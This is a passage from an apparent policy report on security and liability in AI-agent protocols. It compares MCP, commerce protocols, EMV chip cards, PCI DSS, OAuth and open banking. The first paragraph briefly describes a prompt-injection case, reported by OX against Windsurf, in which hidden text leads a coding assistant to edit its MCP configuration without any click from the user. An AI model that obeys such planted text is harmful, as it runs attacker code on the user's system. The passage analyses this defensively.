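Whether a safer default in the SDK would help depends on who can write to the configuration file. If a user deliberately installs a server, Anthropic is right that checking the command achieves little, because an attacker can put the harmful code in the server itself. But some applications let outsiders influence the file, for example through a web form or through hidden text that causes a coding assistant to edit it. OX reported a hidden-text attack on the coding tool Windsurf that needed no click from the user. In these cases the user never chose to run anything, and a safer default would help.

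OX sells products that detect this problem, and its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is best read as an upper limit. The successful attacks on live platforms are much better evidence. The opt-in flag looks like the most reasonable of OX's proposals, since it targets the dangerous cases without affecting most existing servers.

Model Context Protocol's current *Security Best Practices* makes applications responsible for warning users. An application that offers one-click setup of local servers MUST show the complete command, warn that it runs code on the user's system, and get explicit approval. It SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox, but doesn't have to. A prompt at setup doesn't help if someone changes the configuration file by another route, and it relies on the user to recognise a dangerous command.

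Under this arrangement, each application developer compares its own *s* with its own *c*, and some will do nothing. A change to the SDKs would have imposed *c* on everyone at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* notes that Anthropic still maintained the reference SDKs after handing MCP to a foundation. Anthropic could therefore have changed the default for everyone, much as the browser makers could. If it ever requires manifests, the change will take more work than it would have in April 2026, because more local servers will need them.

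### Competition between commerce protocols

No single protocol has locked in the agent commerce market. Google's AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and the Personal Agent Protocol serve partly different purposes but overlap on how an agent gets permission to buy. A shop can support several and drop one without cutting itself off from every agent.

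This gives protocol writers a reason to improve their protocols. A bank that loses money under a protocol with weak evidence of consent can favour one with stronger evidence. New protocols can also change quickly while few products depend on them. The Personal Agent Protocol moved to more specific permissions about five weeks after its first draft, although nothing shows that rivals prompted the change.

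Competition can also favour the least demanding rule. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a strict protocol costs a shop 3 and gives it a security benefit of 1, while a lax one costs 1 and has no security benefit. If both bring the same customers, the shop chooses the lax protocol because its net cost is 1 rather than 2. A penalty of more than 1 for using the lax protocol would reverse the choice. Agent companies have a similar incentive, because every extra confirmation screen may lose them a sale.

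Supporting several protocols doesn't solve this. If a shop accepts both a strict and a lax protocol, a fraudster will use the lax one, just as an attacker will use an old version of a protocol if systems still accept it. The strict protocol then protects only the customers whose agents use it.

Whether competition raises or lowers standards probably depends on whether the party that chooses the protocol also bears the losses. Banks and card networks bear some of the cost of payment fraud and can refuse transactions, so competition is more likely to raise standards for payment evidence. Customers bear most of the harm when an agent collects too much personal data, but they rarely choose the protocol and would find it hard to compare the options. Even Lane (2026), who writes about software interfaces professionally, describes in *Someone Mapped Who Is Standardizing Agentic Commerce* spending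 a lot of time keeping track of who is working on what.

Open competition between protocols may not last long. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rival AI companies were working together on protocols so that their agents could communicate. A single commerce protocol would stop companies from choosing a laxer one, but it would leave shops and banks that wanted stricter rules without an alternative.

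## Chip cards: how the card networks enforced EMV through liability

Nearly everyone had adopted the magnetic stripe on payment cards, though it was insecure. Chips were safer and could work alongside the stripe, but a shop that bought a chip reader mostly protected the banks that had issued its customers' cards. The card networks dealt with this by changing who paid for fraud. The chip standard, EMV, is named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which wrote it.

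### How the chip defeats a copied card

A magnetic stripe gives the terminal the same data at every purchase, including the account number, the expiry date and a verification code. A criminal who reads the stripe once, for example with a device hidden in a fuel pump, can write the data onto a blank card. A chip holds a secret key that it never reveals. When the bank approves a purchase online, the process is roughly as follows:

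1. The terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number.
2. The chip adds the next value of its transaction counter and uses its key to compute a short code from all of these.
3. The terminal sends the details and the code through the card network to the issuer, the bank that issued the card.
4. The issuer can derive the same key. It recomputes the code and refuses the payment if the two don't match.

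Someone who records this exchange gets a code that works for only one purchase. A copied stripe doesn't help at a chip terminal either. The stripe's data includes a marker showing that the card has a chip, so the terminal prompts for the chip, which the counterfeit lacks. If the criminal changes the marker, the stripe's verification code no longer matches. The criminal can pretend the chip is broken and swipe the card, but the terminal reports this to the issuer, which can decline the purchase.

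A terminal without a chip reader still accepts a copied magnetic stripe. The chip also doesn't help when a customer types a card number into a website. It shows only that the card is genuine, so a PIN or signature has to show that the person holding it is the owner.

### Who writes the specification and who enforces it

French banks had put chips on their cards by the early 1990s, but they used a national design that foreign terminals couldn't read. Europay, Mastercard and Visa developed a common specification in the mid-1990s, and in February 1999 they set up a company, EMVCo, to maintain it. Europay merged with Mastercard in 2002, the Japanese network JCB bought a third of EMVCo in 2004, and American Express later acquired a quarter from the other three owners, according to Finextra's *American Express acquires EMVCo stake*. UnionPay and Discover joined in 2013 (EMVCo, 2024).

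These six networks own EMVCo today, and each has two representatives on EMVCo's Board of Managers. Banks, shops and manufacturers can become Associates, who comment on drafts. Some Associates also sit on a Board of Advisors, which votes on whether a specification is ready for publication. This board provided only strategic input until it gained the vote.

Each card network separately requires the use of EMVCo's specifications through a chain of contracts. EMVCo itself doesn't require anyone to use them. The network sets rules for its member banks, and a shop's bank, called the acquirer, passes the relevant rules on to the shop. A shop that wants to take Visa cards must therefore accept Visa's rules on fraud losses.

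### One counterfeit purchase, before and after October 2015

Visa announced in August 2011 that it would change its US rules on counterfeit cards in October 2015. In 2012, Mastercard, Discover and American Express also announced changes for October 2015.

Suppose a criminal copies the magnetic stripe of a chip card and uses the copy to buy a $500 television at a shop that has no chip reader. The terminal reads the stripe, and the issuer approves the payment. The cardholder later reports the charge, and the issuer refunds the $500.

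Before October 2015, the issuer normally bore this loss, as long as the shop had followed the rules for accepting cards. Under the new rules, the issuer sends the charge back through the network to the acquirer (a chargeback). The acquirer pays the issuer and recovers the $500 from the shop under their contract, so the shop loses both the television and the money.

| Does the card have a chip? | Can the shop read chips? | Who bears a counterfeit loss after October 2015? |
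|---|---|---|
| No | No | Issuer |
| No | Yes | Issuer |
| Yes | No | Shop, through its acquirer |
| Yes | Yes | Issuer |

The liability rule gave both issuers and shops a reason to adopt chips. An issuer couldn't shift fraud losses to shops until it had paid for chip cards, and each chip card it sent out increased the risk for shops without chip readers. Nobody had to stop using the magnetic stripe, so a shop that upgraded early lost no customers. In terms of the switching model, the old and new versions were compatible, and the networks added a penalty for not switching.

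Merchants with more fraud faced a larger penalty. If a new terminal costs $600 (an illustrative figure), an electronics shop that faces $5,000 of counterfeit-card purchases a year should buy one at once, while a café that faces $20 a year has little financial reason to. The networks also made exceptions where the change was expensive. They eventually extended the deadline to April 2021 for filling stations, which had to replace or refit their pumps.

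### Adoption and the movement of fraud online

Visa (2019) counted 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chips in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019, or 80% of storefronts. Between the third quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at shops that had completed the upgrade and 62% across all shops. These are Visa's own figures, and it counted a shop as fully upgraded only if chips handled 75% of its in-person payments by value. But the larger drop at upgraded shops is what one would expect if the chip itself was stopping the fraud.

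It is harder to say how much adoption the liability shift caused. Some banks and shops would have changed anyway, because criminals had stolen about 40 million card numbers from Target in 2013 and a 2014 executive order required federal agencies to move to chip cards with PINs. Still, chip use was low until late 2015 and then rose sharply, and that timing suggests the liability shift mattered a great deal.

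Total fraud didn't fall at first. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, used data from the card networks to compare the year of the shift with the year after:

| US card payments, excluding cash withdrawals | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person value authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit fraud | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
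| All in-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud, such as online purchases | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total fraud | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion |

Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell. Part of the increase was probably unrelated to chips, since people were also buying more online. Gerdes and colleagues caution that two years of data support only limited conclusions.

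The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a December 2025 report on debit cards from large issuers, states that fraud moved to remote purchases as chips made in-person payments safer. EMV reduced the kind of fraud it was designed to stop, but total fraud losses on these cards rose from $7.80 per $10,000 spent in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023. Remote purchases accounted for 54% of the 2023 losses and counterfeit cards for 17.5%.

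### The United Kingdom's earlier change

The United Kingdom went through the same change about a decade earlier. From January 2005, a British shop without a chip reader could be liable for counterfeit purchases, and from February 2006 customers with chip cards generally had to enter a PIN. Fraud in British shops fell, but criminals used copied magnetic stripes from British cards in countries that still relied on stripes, including the United States. They also moved online, and remote fraud on UK cards rose from about £150 million in 2004 to nearly £330 million in 2008.

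American banks and networks could therefore have expected much the same. King (2019), in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, examined the United Kingdom, France and Australia partly to see what the United States might face next. The United States had also remained a convenient place to use cards copied elsewhere because it adopted chips late.

The main difference was that US networks let issuers choose a signature instead of a PIN. A signature does little to stop a thief who has the real card. US fraud with lost or stolen cards rose from $730 million in 2015 to $810 million in 2016, while counterfeit fraud fell.

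### The merchants' objections

US retailers objected to the cost of new terminals, the time it took to certify them, the optional PIN, and their lack of control over EMVCo. They were being asked to pay for equipment that mainly reduced the banks' losses, under rules the networks had written.

The objection about EMVCo is only partly right today. The six networks still own and manage the company, but a retailer on its Board of Advisors can vote on a specification. Even full voting rights in EMVCo would not have given retailers a say in the liability shift, because each network sets its liability rules outside EMVCo.

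Merchants had a stronger complaint about certification. A shop could buy a chip terminal and still bear the losses until its acquirer and the networks had approved the installation. The Florida grocer B&R Supermarket said it had bought the equipment in time but was still waiting for certification when the chargebacks began. Visa responded in June 2016 by simplifying certification. It also stopped issuers from charging back counterfeit purchases under $25 and limited how many they could charge back on one account.

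The retailer Home Depot sued Visa and Mastercard in 2016, arguing that they had kept a less secure method than PINs to protect their fees. Gerdes and colleagues found a fraud rate of 3.99 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for in-person transactions with a PIN in 2015, against 12.78 without one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of PINs because the PIN figure includes cash withdrawals and very few credit card payments. The networks replied that a PIN is also a fixed secret that criminals can steal, and that chips addressed the larger problem. Lost and stolen cards did account for only 11% of card fraud by value in 2016, but by 2023 they made up 22% of the losses in the Federal Reserve's debit card data.

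Retailers have also used those data to argue that the networks are still moving costs onto them. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* points out that shops' share of debit fraud losses rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, while issuers' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. The figures are accurate, but the Federal Reserve attributes much of the increase for shops to the growth of remote purchases, where shops have always borne most of the losses. Their share of remote losses fell slightly.

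### B&R Supermarket v. Visa

B&R filed an antitrust suit against the networks in March 2016. According to the class notice in Hispanic PR Wire (2025), the suit alleged that Visa, Mastercard, Discover and American Express had conspired to move billions of dollars of chargebacks from banks to merchants through nearly identical rules. The networks denied this.

Antitrust law allows competitors to adopt similar rules independently, but prohibits them from agreeing to do so where the agreement unreasonably restrains competition. The facts are consistent with either independent decisions or such an agreement. A shop uses one terminal for all four networks, so a common date spared it from dealing with four sets of changes. The common date also prevented shops from avoiding the new rule by steering customers to a network with a later date.

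No court has decided which reading is right, because all four networks settled. Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Ink $200 Million Deal in Charge-Liability Suit* (2025) reported that Visa agreed to pay $119.7 million and Mastercard $79.8 million in October 2025. With earlier settlements by Discover and American Express, the total is $231.7 million. Digital Transactions reports that the case covers chargebacks from the first two years after the shift. The court preliminarily approved the settlements in an October 2025 order.

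The settlements pay merchants for past chargebacks but set no precedent on how far competing networks may coordinate on a liability rule. Networks that want a common rule for agent purchases face the same legal risk.

### PCI DSS in state law

The networks also used contracts to impose security rules on anyone who stores or handles card data. These rules form the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Five networks founded the council that maintains it in 2006. A shop that violates the standard can face penalties through its acquirer, and three US states have gone further:

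- **Minnesota** passed a law in 2007 that copies one of the standard's central rules. Companies may not keep sensitive data, such as the full contents of the stripe, after a payment is approved. If a company breaks this rule and suffers a breach, it must reimburse banks for costs such as replacing cards.
- **Nevada** passed a law in 2009 that requires businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. A business that complies is generally not liable for damages from a breach.
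- **Washington** passed a law in 2010 that lets banks recover the cost of replacing cards from large businesses that failed to take reasonable care. It exempts businesses that had recently passed a PCI DSS assessment.

Minnesota's legislators wrote a specific rule into law. Nevada's law instead refers to the current version of the networks' standard, so the networks' council can change what Nevada businesses have to do without a vote in the legislature.

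### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Unlike a thief with a counterfeit card, a shopping agent has some permission to use the account, and the dispute is over how much. AP2 records the limits of that permission in signed mandates. It lists the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the payment network as parties who might be accountable for a wrong purchase.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis of US law by the law firm Goodwin, separates a user's disputes with the bank from those with the agent's provider. It considers the law on disputes with the bank largely settled, although it is unclear whether the federal debit card rule on people who exceed their instructions also covers software agents. For credit cards, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the user's conduct made it reasonable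 for others to believe that the agent could act.

If a user tells an agent to buy running shoes for less than $120 with a US credit card, the likely results are:

| What goes wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A thief uses the card details without the agent | Unauthorised, so the cardholder owes $50 at most |
| The agent pays $150 | Arguably authorised, so the user may have to claim against the agent's provider |
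| The agent buys road shoes and the user wanted trail shoes | Probably authorised, so the user depends on the shop's returns policy |
| The shop sends a different model | The user can dispute the charge, and the shop usually bears the loss |

Users have a reason to present the third case as the fourth, because credit card law lets them dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin warns shops about this, and notes that large shops can use contracts to pass the risk to the agent's provider while small ones often can't. It also gives the example of an agent that books a one-hour flight connection for a passenger who has to clear customs and recheck bags. The booking follows every instruction, but the user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

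### What the networks' agent programmes provide

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Goodwin explains that Visa requires agent providers to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. A provider that complies is likely to avoid network penalties, but its customers can still sue it.

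Visa also appears to have placed losses from agent mistakes on users. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* cites a rule from October 2026 that makes cardholders responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider. Chargeflow sells chargeback services to shops, but TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* describes the rule the same way. Both also found that shops and banks have no special procedure for disputes over agent mistakes. If the user disputes the purchase anyway, the ordinary rules for online payments apply, and the shop usually pays unless it wins the dispute. The shop can sometimes move fraud losses to the issuer by using an authenticated payment method.

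American Express has chosen the opposite approach, announcing in April 2026 that it would protect customers against mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes this protection as a future one and limits it to eligible customers whose agents send the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. This is closer to the EMV liability shift, since it rewards a provider's users when the provider adopts the technical standard. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can make this promise without first persuading thousands of banks. Mastercard says it is still working out with its partners whether the shop, the developer or the user should be liable.

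EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework on 1 September for Intent Services, shared records of what a user has authorised. Suppose a user gives an agent a grocery budget of $400 a month. Each shop sees only its own sales, so none can tell when the agent has spent the total. With a shared record, the payment companies could check the remaining budget before each purchase. EMVCo also plans to consider a standard signal that an agent took part in a transaction. Without one, banks can't reliably apply a separate rule to agent purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* points out that nobody has to adopt the framework yet.

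Nine days later, Ant International (2026), which runs the Alipay+ wallet network, announced work with Mastercard and Visa on recognising each other's checks of agents. The companies plan to link each agent to a verified operator, agree on shared certification requirements and monitor transactions. Each network will still decide for itself which agents to accept. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, criticises the plan for having no specifications, governance or timeline. The plan also leaves open who pays when a certified agent makes a mistake, even though EMV's liability rules were what made shops act.

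### Where consumer law overrides network rules

Network rules bind banks and shops by contract, but they can't override consumers' legal rights. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, regardless of the card agreement. Consumers also can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards. Visa's rule on agents can therefore make cardholders pay only where the law treats the purchase as authorised or leaves the question open. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, expects that agent payments may reveal more gaps in that act. Its members have an interest in how Congress or regulators fill those gaps, because a broader definition of "unauthorised" would move losses to banks.

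EU law offers a simpler remedy for many mistakes. Consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so a user whose agent chose road shoes doesn't have to prove what they told the agent. The right has exceptions, including flights and goods made to order, and an agent's mistake on these can be expensive.

### Where the analogy fails

Under the EMV liability shift, the networks could assign a loss without investigating the purchase, because every party could check the payment record to see whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal had read it. The networks could write a similar rule for agents, for example that the agent's provider pays whenever a purchase has no valid mandate or exceeds the mandate's limit. That rule would settle the dispute over the $150 shoes but not the one over trail shoes, because no field in the payment record shows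 what the user meant.

Agents can also avoid the networks' programmes. A browser agent that types in a saved card number may look like an ordinary online customer, and its provider can build it without registering with Visa. If the networks made registered providers pay for more mistakes, some providers would have a reason to stay unregistered, and losses could move to purchases the new rules don't cover, as fraud did after EMV.

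Most agent protocols have no equivalent of a card network. The AAIF maintains MCP and A2A but has no contract with most of the companies that use them, and it doesn't handle their money. If a badly secured MCP server leaks a customer's order history, there is no payment to reverse and no acquirer from which to recover the cost. A large customer or cloud platform could write penalties into its contracts, but these would bind only its own suppliers. Other parties would have to go to court and prove who caused the loss.

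## OAuth: from a company draft to a requirement in banking

A few developers wrote OAuth, which MCP uses for authorization, as a voluntary specification, also without the backing of a card network. It became popular but left many security decisions to each company. Banks in several countries now use a much stricter version, largely because public authorities required them to.

### Passwords for other websites

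In 2007, a website that wanted to import a user's contacts from Gmail often asked for the user's Gmail password. The site could then also read and send the user's email. The user could stop it only by changing the password, which cut off every other service that had it. Google, Yahoo, AOL and Flickr each offered a safer method for their own accounts, but *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1* (Messina, 2007) pointed out that small developers couldn't support them all, so most asked for passwords instead. Messina compared OAuth to a valet key, which lets an attendant park a car but not open the boot.

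Twitter and the bookmarking site Ma.gnolia ran into the problem when they wanted to support OpenID, a login system that left users with no password to give to other software. *Flickr, Twitter, OAuth*, a first-hand account from 2009, describes how some of the developers met one night, picked the minimum features they needed from existing company systems, and wrote half a page. The first public draft followed in September 2007, with pledges of support from Twitter and several start-ups.

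Even this was too slow to stop many Twitter users from giving their passwords to other sites. Blaine Cook, who had helped start OAuth at Twitter, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2008) that the company's programming interface became popular before OAuth was ready.

### Hammer's resignation

The developers took OAuth to the IETF, where a working group began a second version. OAuth 1.0 had required an application to sign each request cryptographically, which many developers found difficult. OAuth 2.0 dropped the signatures and relied on HTTPS to protect its "bearer tokens", which work for anyone who holds them. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 as RFC 6749 in October 2012.

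By then its lead author and editor, Eran Hammer, had resigned and asked for his name to be removed from the document. In *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell* (2012), Hammer blamed a conflict between web developers, who wanted a simple protocol, and enterprise software companies, which wanted one that fit their existing systems. The web developers gradually left, and the remaining members settled many disagreements by letting each implementer choose. OAuth 2.0 did not require a particular token type, token expiry, or a particular way for an application to prove its identity, and it set no limits on extensions. Hammer concluded that "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant". He thought security experts could use it safely, but most developers probably would not.

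Others had similar experiences. *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012), whose author had managed the OAuth server at the Russian company Yandex, criticizes the specification for not fixing even the web addresses to which applications send their requests. RFC 6749 itself warns, in a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *The Road to Hell Is Authenticated by Facebook*, that its many optional parts will probably lead to implementations that can't work together. It was written with the expectation that this would be solved by later profiles, which are stricter versions of a specification that remove options for a particular use.

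Weeden (2012) defended OAuth 2.0's flexibility in *OAuth 2.0 Musings*, disclosing that he was an architect of an IBM product that used OAuth. He argued that the protocol made client software so simple that developers hardly needed reusable code, and gave Facebook's popular interface as an example. He added that customers had decided the extra security of signatures was not worth the complexity. He expected standard patterns to emerge as people gained experience.

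Participants also disputed who had controlled the working group. In the IETF mailing-list thread *Oauth blog post* (2012), Hannes Tschofenig replied that the IETF is open to everyone, including companies that make enterprise software. Another participant asked whether it was acceptable for corporations to dominate an "open" process. Corporations can still dominate a process that is open to everyone, since a start-up's developer may not have three years of paid time to take part.

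Weeden was right about adoption, as OAuth 2.0 became the usual way to protect access to online accounts. Its flexibility probably helped, because large providers could adopt it without rebuilding their systems. Another reason was that developers who wanted to connect to Google often had to use it, whether or not they liked it.

### What optional security cost

*More Guidelines Than Rules*, by Shernan, Carter and colleagues, later measured how companies used this freedom. It studied request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a user's browser start an OAuth connection that the user didn't ask for. If the user is already logged in and has approved the application before, the provider may grant access without asking again. An application can prevent this by sending a hard-to-guess value with its request and checking that the same value comes back. OAuth 2.0 requires both sides to protect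 against forgery (MUST) but only recommends this method (SHOULD).

The researchers crawled the 10,000 most popular web domains and found that 25% of the sites using OAuth appeared vulnerable. Of the 13 major providers they examined, including Google and Facebook, only four forced applications to include the protection, while six suggested it and three did not mention it. The mandatory rule thus had limited effect when providers accepted requests that ignored it.

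Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022), in *OAuch*, tested the providers' side more broadly. They ran up to 113 automated tests on each of 100 providers, 75 of them from the 10,000 most popular sites. On average, the providers failed:

- 20% of the tests for MUST requirements
- 56% of the tests for SHOULD requirements
- 81% of the tests for MAY requirements

The most popular sites did no better than the rest. A failed test doesn't always mean an attacker can get in, because the application may have its own protection. The tests flagged 22 providers that might let an attacker lay an invisible copy of the consent page over a harmless-looking page, so that users approve access when they think they are clicking something else. When the researchers tried this attack, it worked on 19 of the 22.

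Earlier researchers had proved OAuth's basic design secure under certain assumptions, so the design was not the main problem. Most of the operators that Philippaerts and colleagues spoke to did not know that safeguards were missing. Others worried about breaking existing applications, or thought application developers should deal with the threat. Some ignored the latest security advice because it was still a draft. A repeat study found that providers had improved after two years, but many still lacked basic protections.

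Providers that supported OpenID Connect, a login system built on OAuth, failed 26% of all tests, compared with 33% for the whole sample. Philippaerts and colleagues suggest that conformance tests may explain the difference, because the consortium behind OpenID Connect offers them and several of these providers had passed them. Another possible explanation is that more careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

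A request for consent can be misleading even when the software works correctly. In May 2017, many Gmail users received an email that appeared to share a document. Zdrnja (2017), in *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs*, found that the email's link led to Google's genuine authorization service. A fake application named "Google Docs" then requested access. Users who approved the request gave the attacker access to their accounts without revealing a password.

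*Google provides explanation on recent Google Docs campaign* (Johnson, 2017) reports Google's statement that the attack affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which was still about a million people. Google stopped it within about an hour, partly by removing the fake applications, which it could do because every application had to register with Google. It later introduced stricter reviews for applications that request access to users' email. Few operators of MCP servers have the staff to do the same.

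### Tightening the rules after deployment

In January 2025 the IETF published RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), in response to continuing attacks on OAuth and its use in riskier areas, including banking and health. The RFC forbids applications from collecting a user's password and exchanging it for a token, which OAuth 2.0 had allowed. It also requires authorization servers to support PKCE, which protects authorization codes with a one-time secret. Only 21 of the 100 providers that Philippaerts and colleagues tested supported it.

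Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules may break existing systems, and recommend upgrading as soon as feasible. The IETF can't force anyone to upgrade. The rules also need regular updates, and by December 2025 the working group had drafted one, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), to cover newly discovered threats.

OAuth 2.1 would combine the main specification with these later rules and remove the features that proved insecure. It is close to the "2.1" that Hammer hoped for in 2012, though far longer than the ten pages he wanted. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt were still revising the draft, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026), in September. MCP has required OAuth 2.1 for web-based authorization since March 2025, although the specification is still unfinished. The stricter text has not been enough to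 secure MCP servers, as Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in the 119 they tested.

### The UK's open banking order

As with Gmail, bank customers who wanted a budgeting app to read their transactions often had to give it their password. Banks had little reason to make access easier for potential competitors.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2016 that large, established banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Its 2017 order required the nine largest providers of current accounts to let other companies access account data and start payments with the customer's permission. They also had to create and pay for the Open Banking Implementation Entity, which would write the common standards. Its leader, a trustee approved by the CMA, could decide matters on which the banks couldn't agree.

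The entity first wrote its own security profile from an early version of FAPI, and later moved the banks to FAPI itself. FAPI, originally short for "Financial-grade API", is a profile of OAuth from the OpenID Foundation, the consortium behind OpenID Connect. It removes many of the choices that Hammer criticised:

| Matter | OAuth 2.0 (2012) | RFC 9700 (2025) | FAPI 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application collects the user's password | Allowed | MUST NOT | Prohibited |
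| PKCE | Did not exist yet | MUST for applications that can't keep a secret, recommended for others | Required |
| How an application proves its identity | Provider decides | Public-key methods recommended | Public-key methods required |
| Tokens that only the right application can use | Optional | SHOULD | Required |

The British banks started with FAPI 1.0, which already had strict rules on the last two matters. If a criminal steals a token from a budgeting app, the bank will refuse it unless the criminal also has the app's private key.

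A strict profile can still contain mistakes. Philippaerts and colleagues describe a formal analysis that found flaws in FAPI. The researchers then corrected the design and proved the revised version secure. More recently, an ambiguity over which server a token was meant for led to fixes in OAuth and FAPI 2.0, according to the blog Musings on Digital Identity.

FAPI doesn't address whether customers understand what they are approving, so the implementation entity also published guidelines for the consent screens. Regulators at first required customers to log in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app's access, and budgeting apps complained that many people dropped out. In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) let customers confirm their consent with the app instead. MCP's developers face a similar choice between frequent prompts and long-lasting permissions, but no regulator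 has set a limit for them.

The CMA also enforced the order. When several banks missed the January 2018 deadline, it issued formal directions with new dates. The OpenID Foundation's test suite let banks show that they had implemented FAPI correctly. Under new payment rules that took effect in January 2018, the FCA began supervising the companies that access accounts. The EU gave companies a similar right of access but named no single body to write the technical standard, and several competing standards emerged.

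Giving one body this much responsibility was risky. In 2021 an independent investigation found serious failures in the implementation entity's governance, and its trustee stepped down. The system still grew to about 15 million users by mid-2025, according to the entity's own count. The order explains only part of this growth, because the payment rules also gave companies a right of access.

### Australia and the United States

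Australia gave its government a larger role. A 2019 law created the Consumer Data Right, and the four largest banks began sharing customers' data in July 2020. A government standards body writes the technical rules, which build on FAPI. The law treats binding standards as a contract between each bank and each company accredited to receive data, so either can go to court if the other doesn't follow them. The competition regulator accredits companies, provides conformance tests and can penalise banks.

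Few people used it at first. A review for the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. The association represents banks that had to pay for the system, which could bias the review, but the figure is low enough that this hardly matters. One likely reason for the low use is that companies could still ask customers for their bank passwords, which was less secure but easier than getting accreditation.

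The United States relied more on industry. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a consortium of banks, financial technology companies and others, developed a standard for sharing account data that also draws on FAPI. By late 2024, before any bank was federally required to use such a standard, FDX counted more than 90 million customer connections. This shows that a standard can spread widely through voluntary adoption, although banks had expected a federal rule for years.

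The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued that rule in October 2024, requiring banks to share customers' data free of charge with companies the customers had authorised. The bureau left the detailed technical standard to recognised standard-setting bodies, and in January 2025 it recognised FDX as one for five years. To qualify, a body had to be open to all interested parties, including consumer groups, and prevent any one interest from dominating its decisions. A bank that followed a recognised body's standard could use this as evidence of compliance, but it did not guarantee that the bank complied.

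Banks had challenged the rule in court as soon as it came out. After a change of administration, the CFPB stopped defending the rule and decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. FDX's standard still worked, but banks no longer faced an imminent ban on charging for access. JPMorgan Chase had already agreed on fees with the data company Plaid that September. The CFPB's recognition of FDX helped settle which format to use, but without an enforceable duty it didn't determine the terms on which banks had to open their systems.

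### What exists for agents

The British and Australian systems combined a duty to open up access, a named body to implement it, a strict profile, conformance tests and a supervisor. Some of these exist for agents, mostly the technical ones.

| Condition | UK banking | Australian banking | US banking | AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to open access | 2017 order and payment rules | 2019 law | 2024 rule, blocked in October 2025 | None |
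| Named implementer | Entity funded by nine banks | Government standards body | FDX, recognised but not exclusive | AAIF for MCP and A2A, with no public appointment |
| Strict profile | FAPI | FAPI with local rules | FDX standard | Partial, in MCP's rules for OAuth |
| Conformance tests | OpenID Foundation's suite | Regulator's suite | FDX certification | MCP suite, but operators don't have to pass it |
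| Supervisor | CMA and FCA | Competition and privacy regulators | CFPB, but it can't enforce the rule | Only regulators with general powers |

MCP is already partly a profile of OAuth, because it removes some of OAuth's options. For example, it requires PKCE and makes servers reject tokens meant for other servers. Developers could make the profile stricter without government help, and could use public advice such as the guidelines on protecting access tokens that NIST (2026) finalised in September. But nobody has to check that a shop's server follows the rules, and the shop doesn't lose access to a market if its server breaks them.

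Amazon has no duty to open access to agents, so it can try to keep a customer's agent out, while a large British bank can't refuse an authorised budgeting app just because the app competes with it. A general duty for agents would be harder to write than the banking one, because the CMA had evidence about one market and could name nine banks. With agents, the company restricting access could be a shop, an AI platform or a payment network, and some have good security reasons for restricting it.

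The existing rules could apply to AI agents that handle bank accounts. An AI company that wants to read British customers' accounts through open banking needs FCA authorisation or an authorised partner, and its agent has to use the same secure connection as any other app. In the United States, the law behind the CFPB's rule gives data rights to consumers and to an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for them. Congress wrote this in 2010 without AI agents in mind, and the CFPB is considering who counts as a representative as it reconsiders the rule.

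Open banking was also easier to standardise because it covers a fairly short list of actions, such as reading transactions and starting a payment. Regulators could decide what consent each one needed, and engineers could test it. MCP tools can do almost anything, so a single profile as strict as banking's would either block useful tools or leave important choices open. Separate profiles for particular uses are more realistic. Looking up and cancelling a shop order would be about as easy to specify as reading a bank balance, but no authority has yet required shops to offer either function to agents.

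## Web standards for privacy and accessibility: with and without legal force

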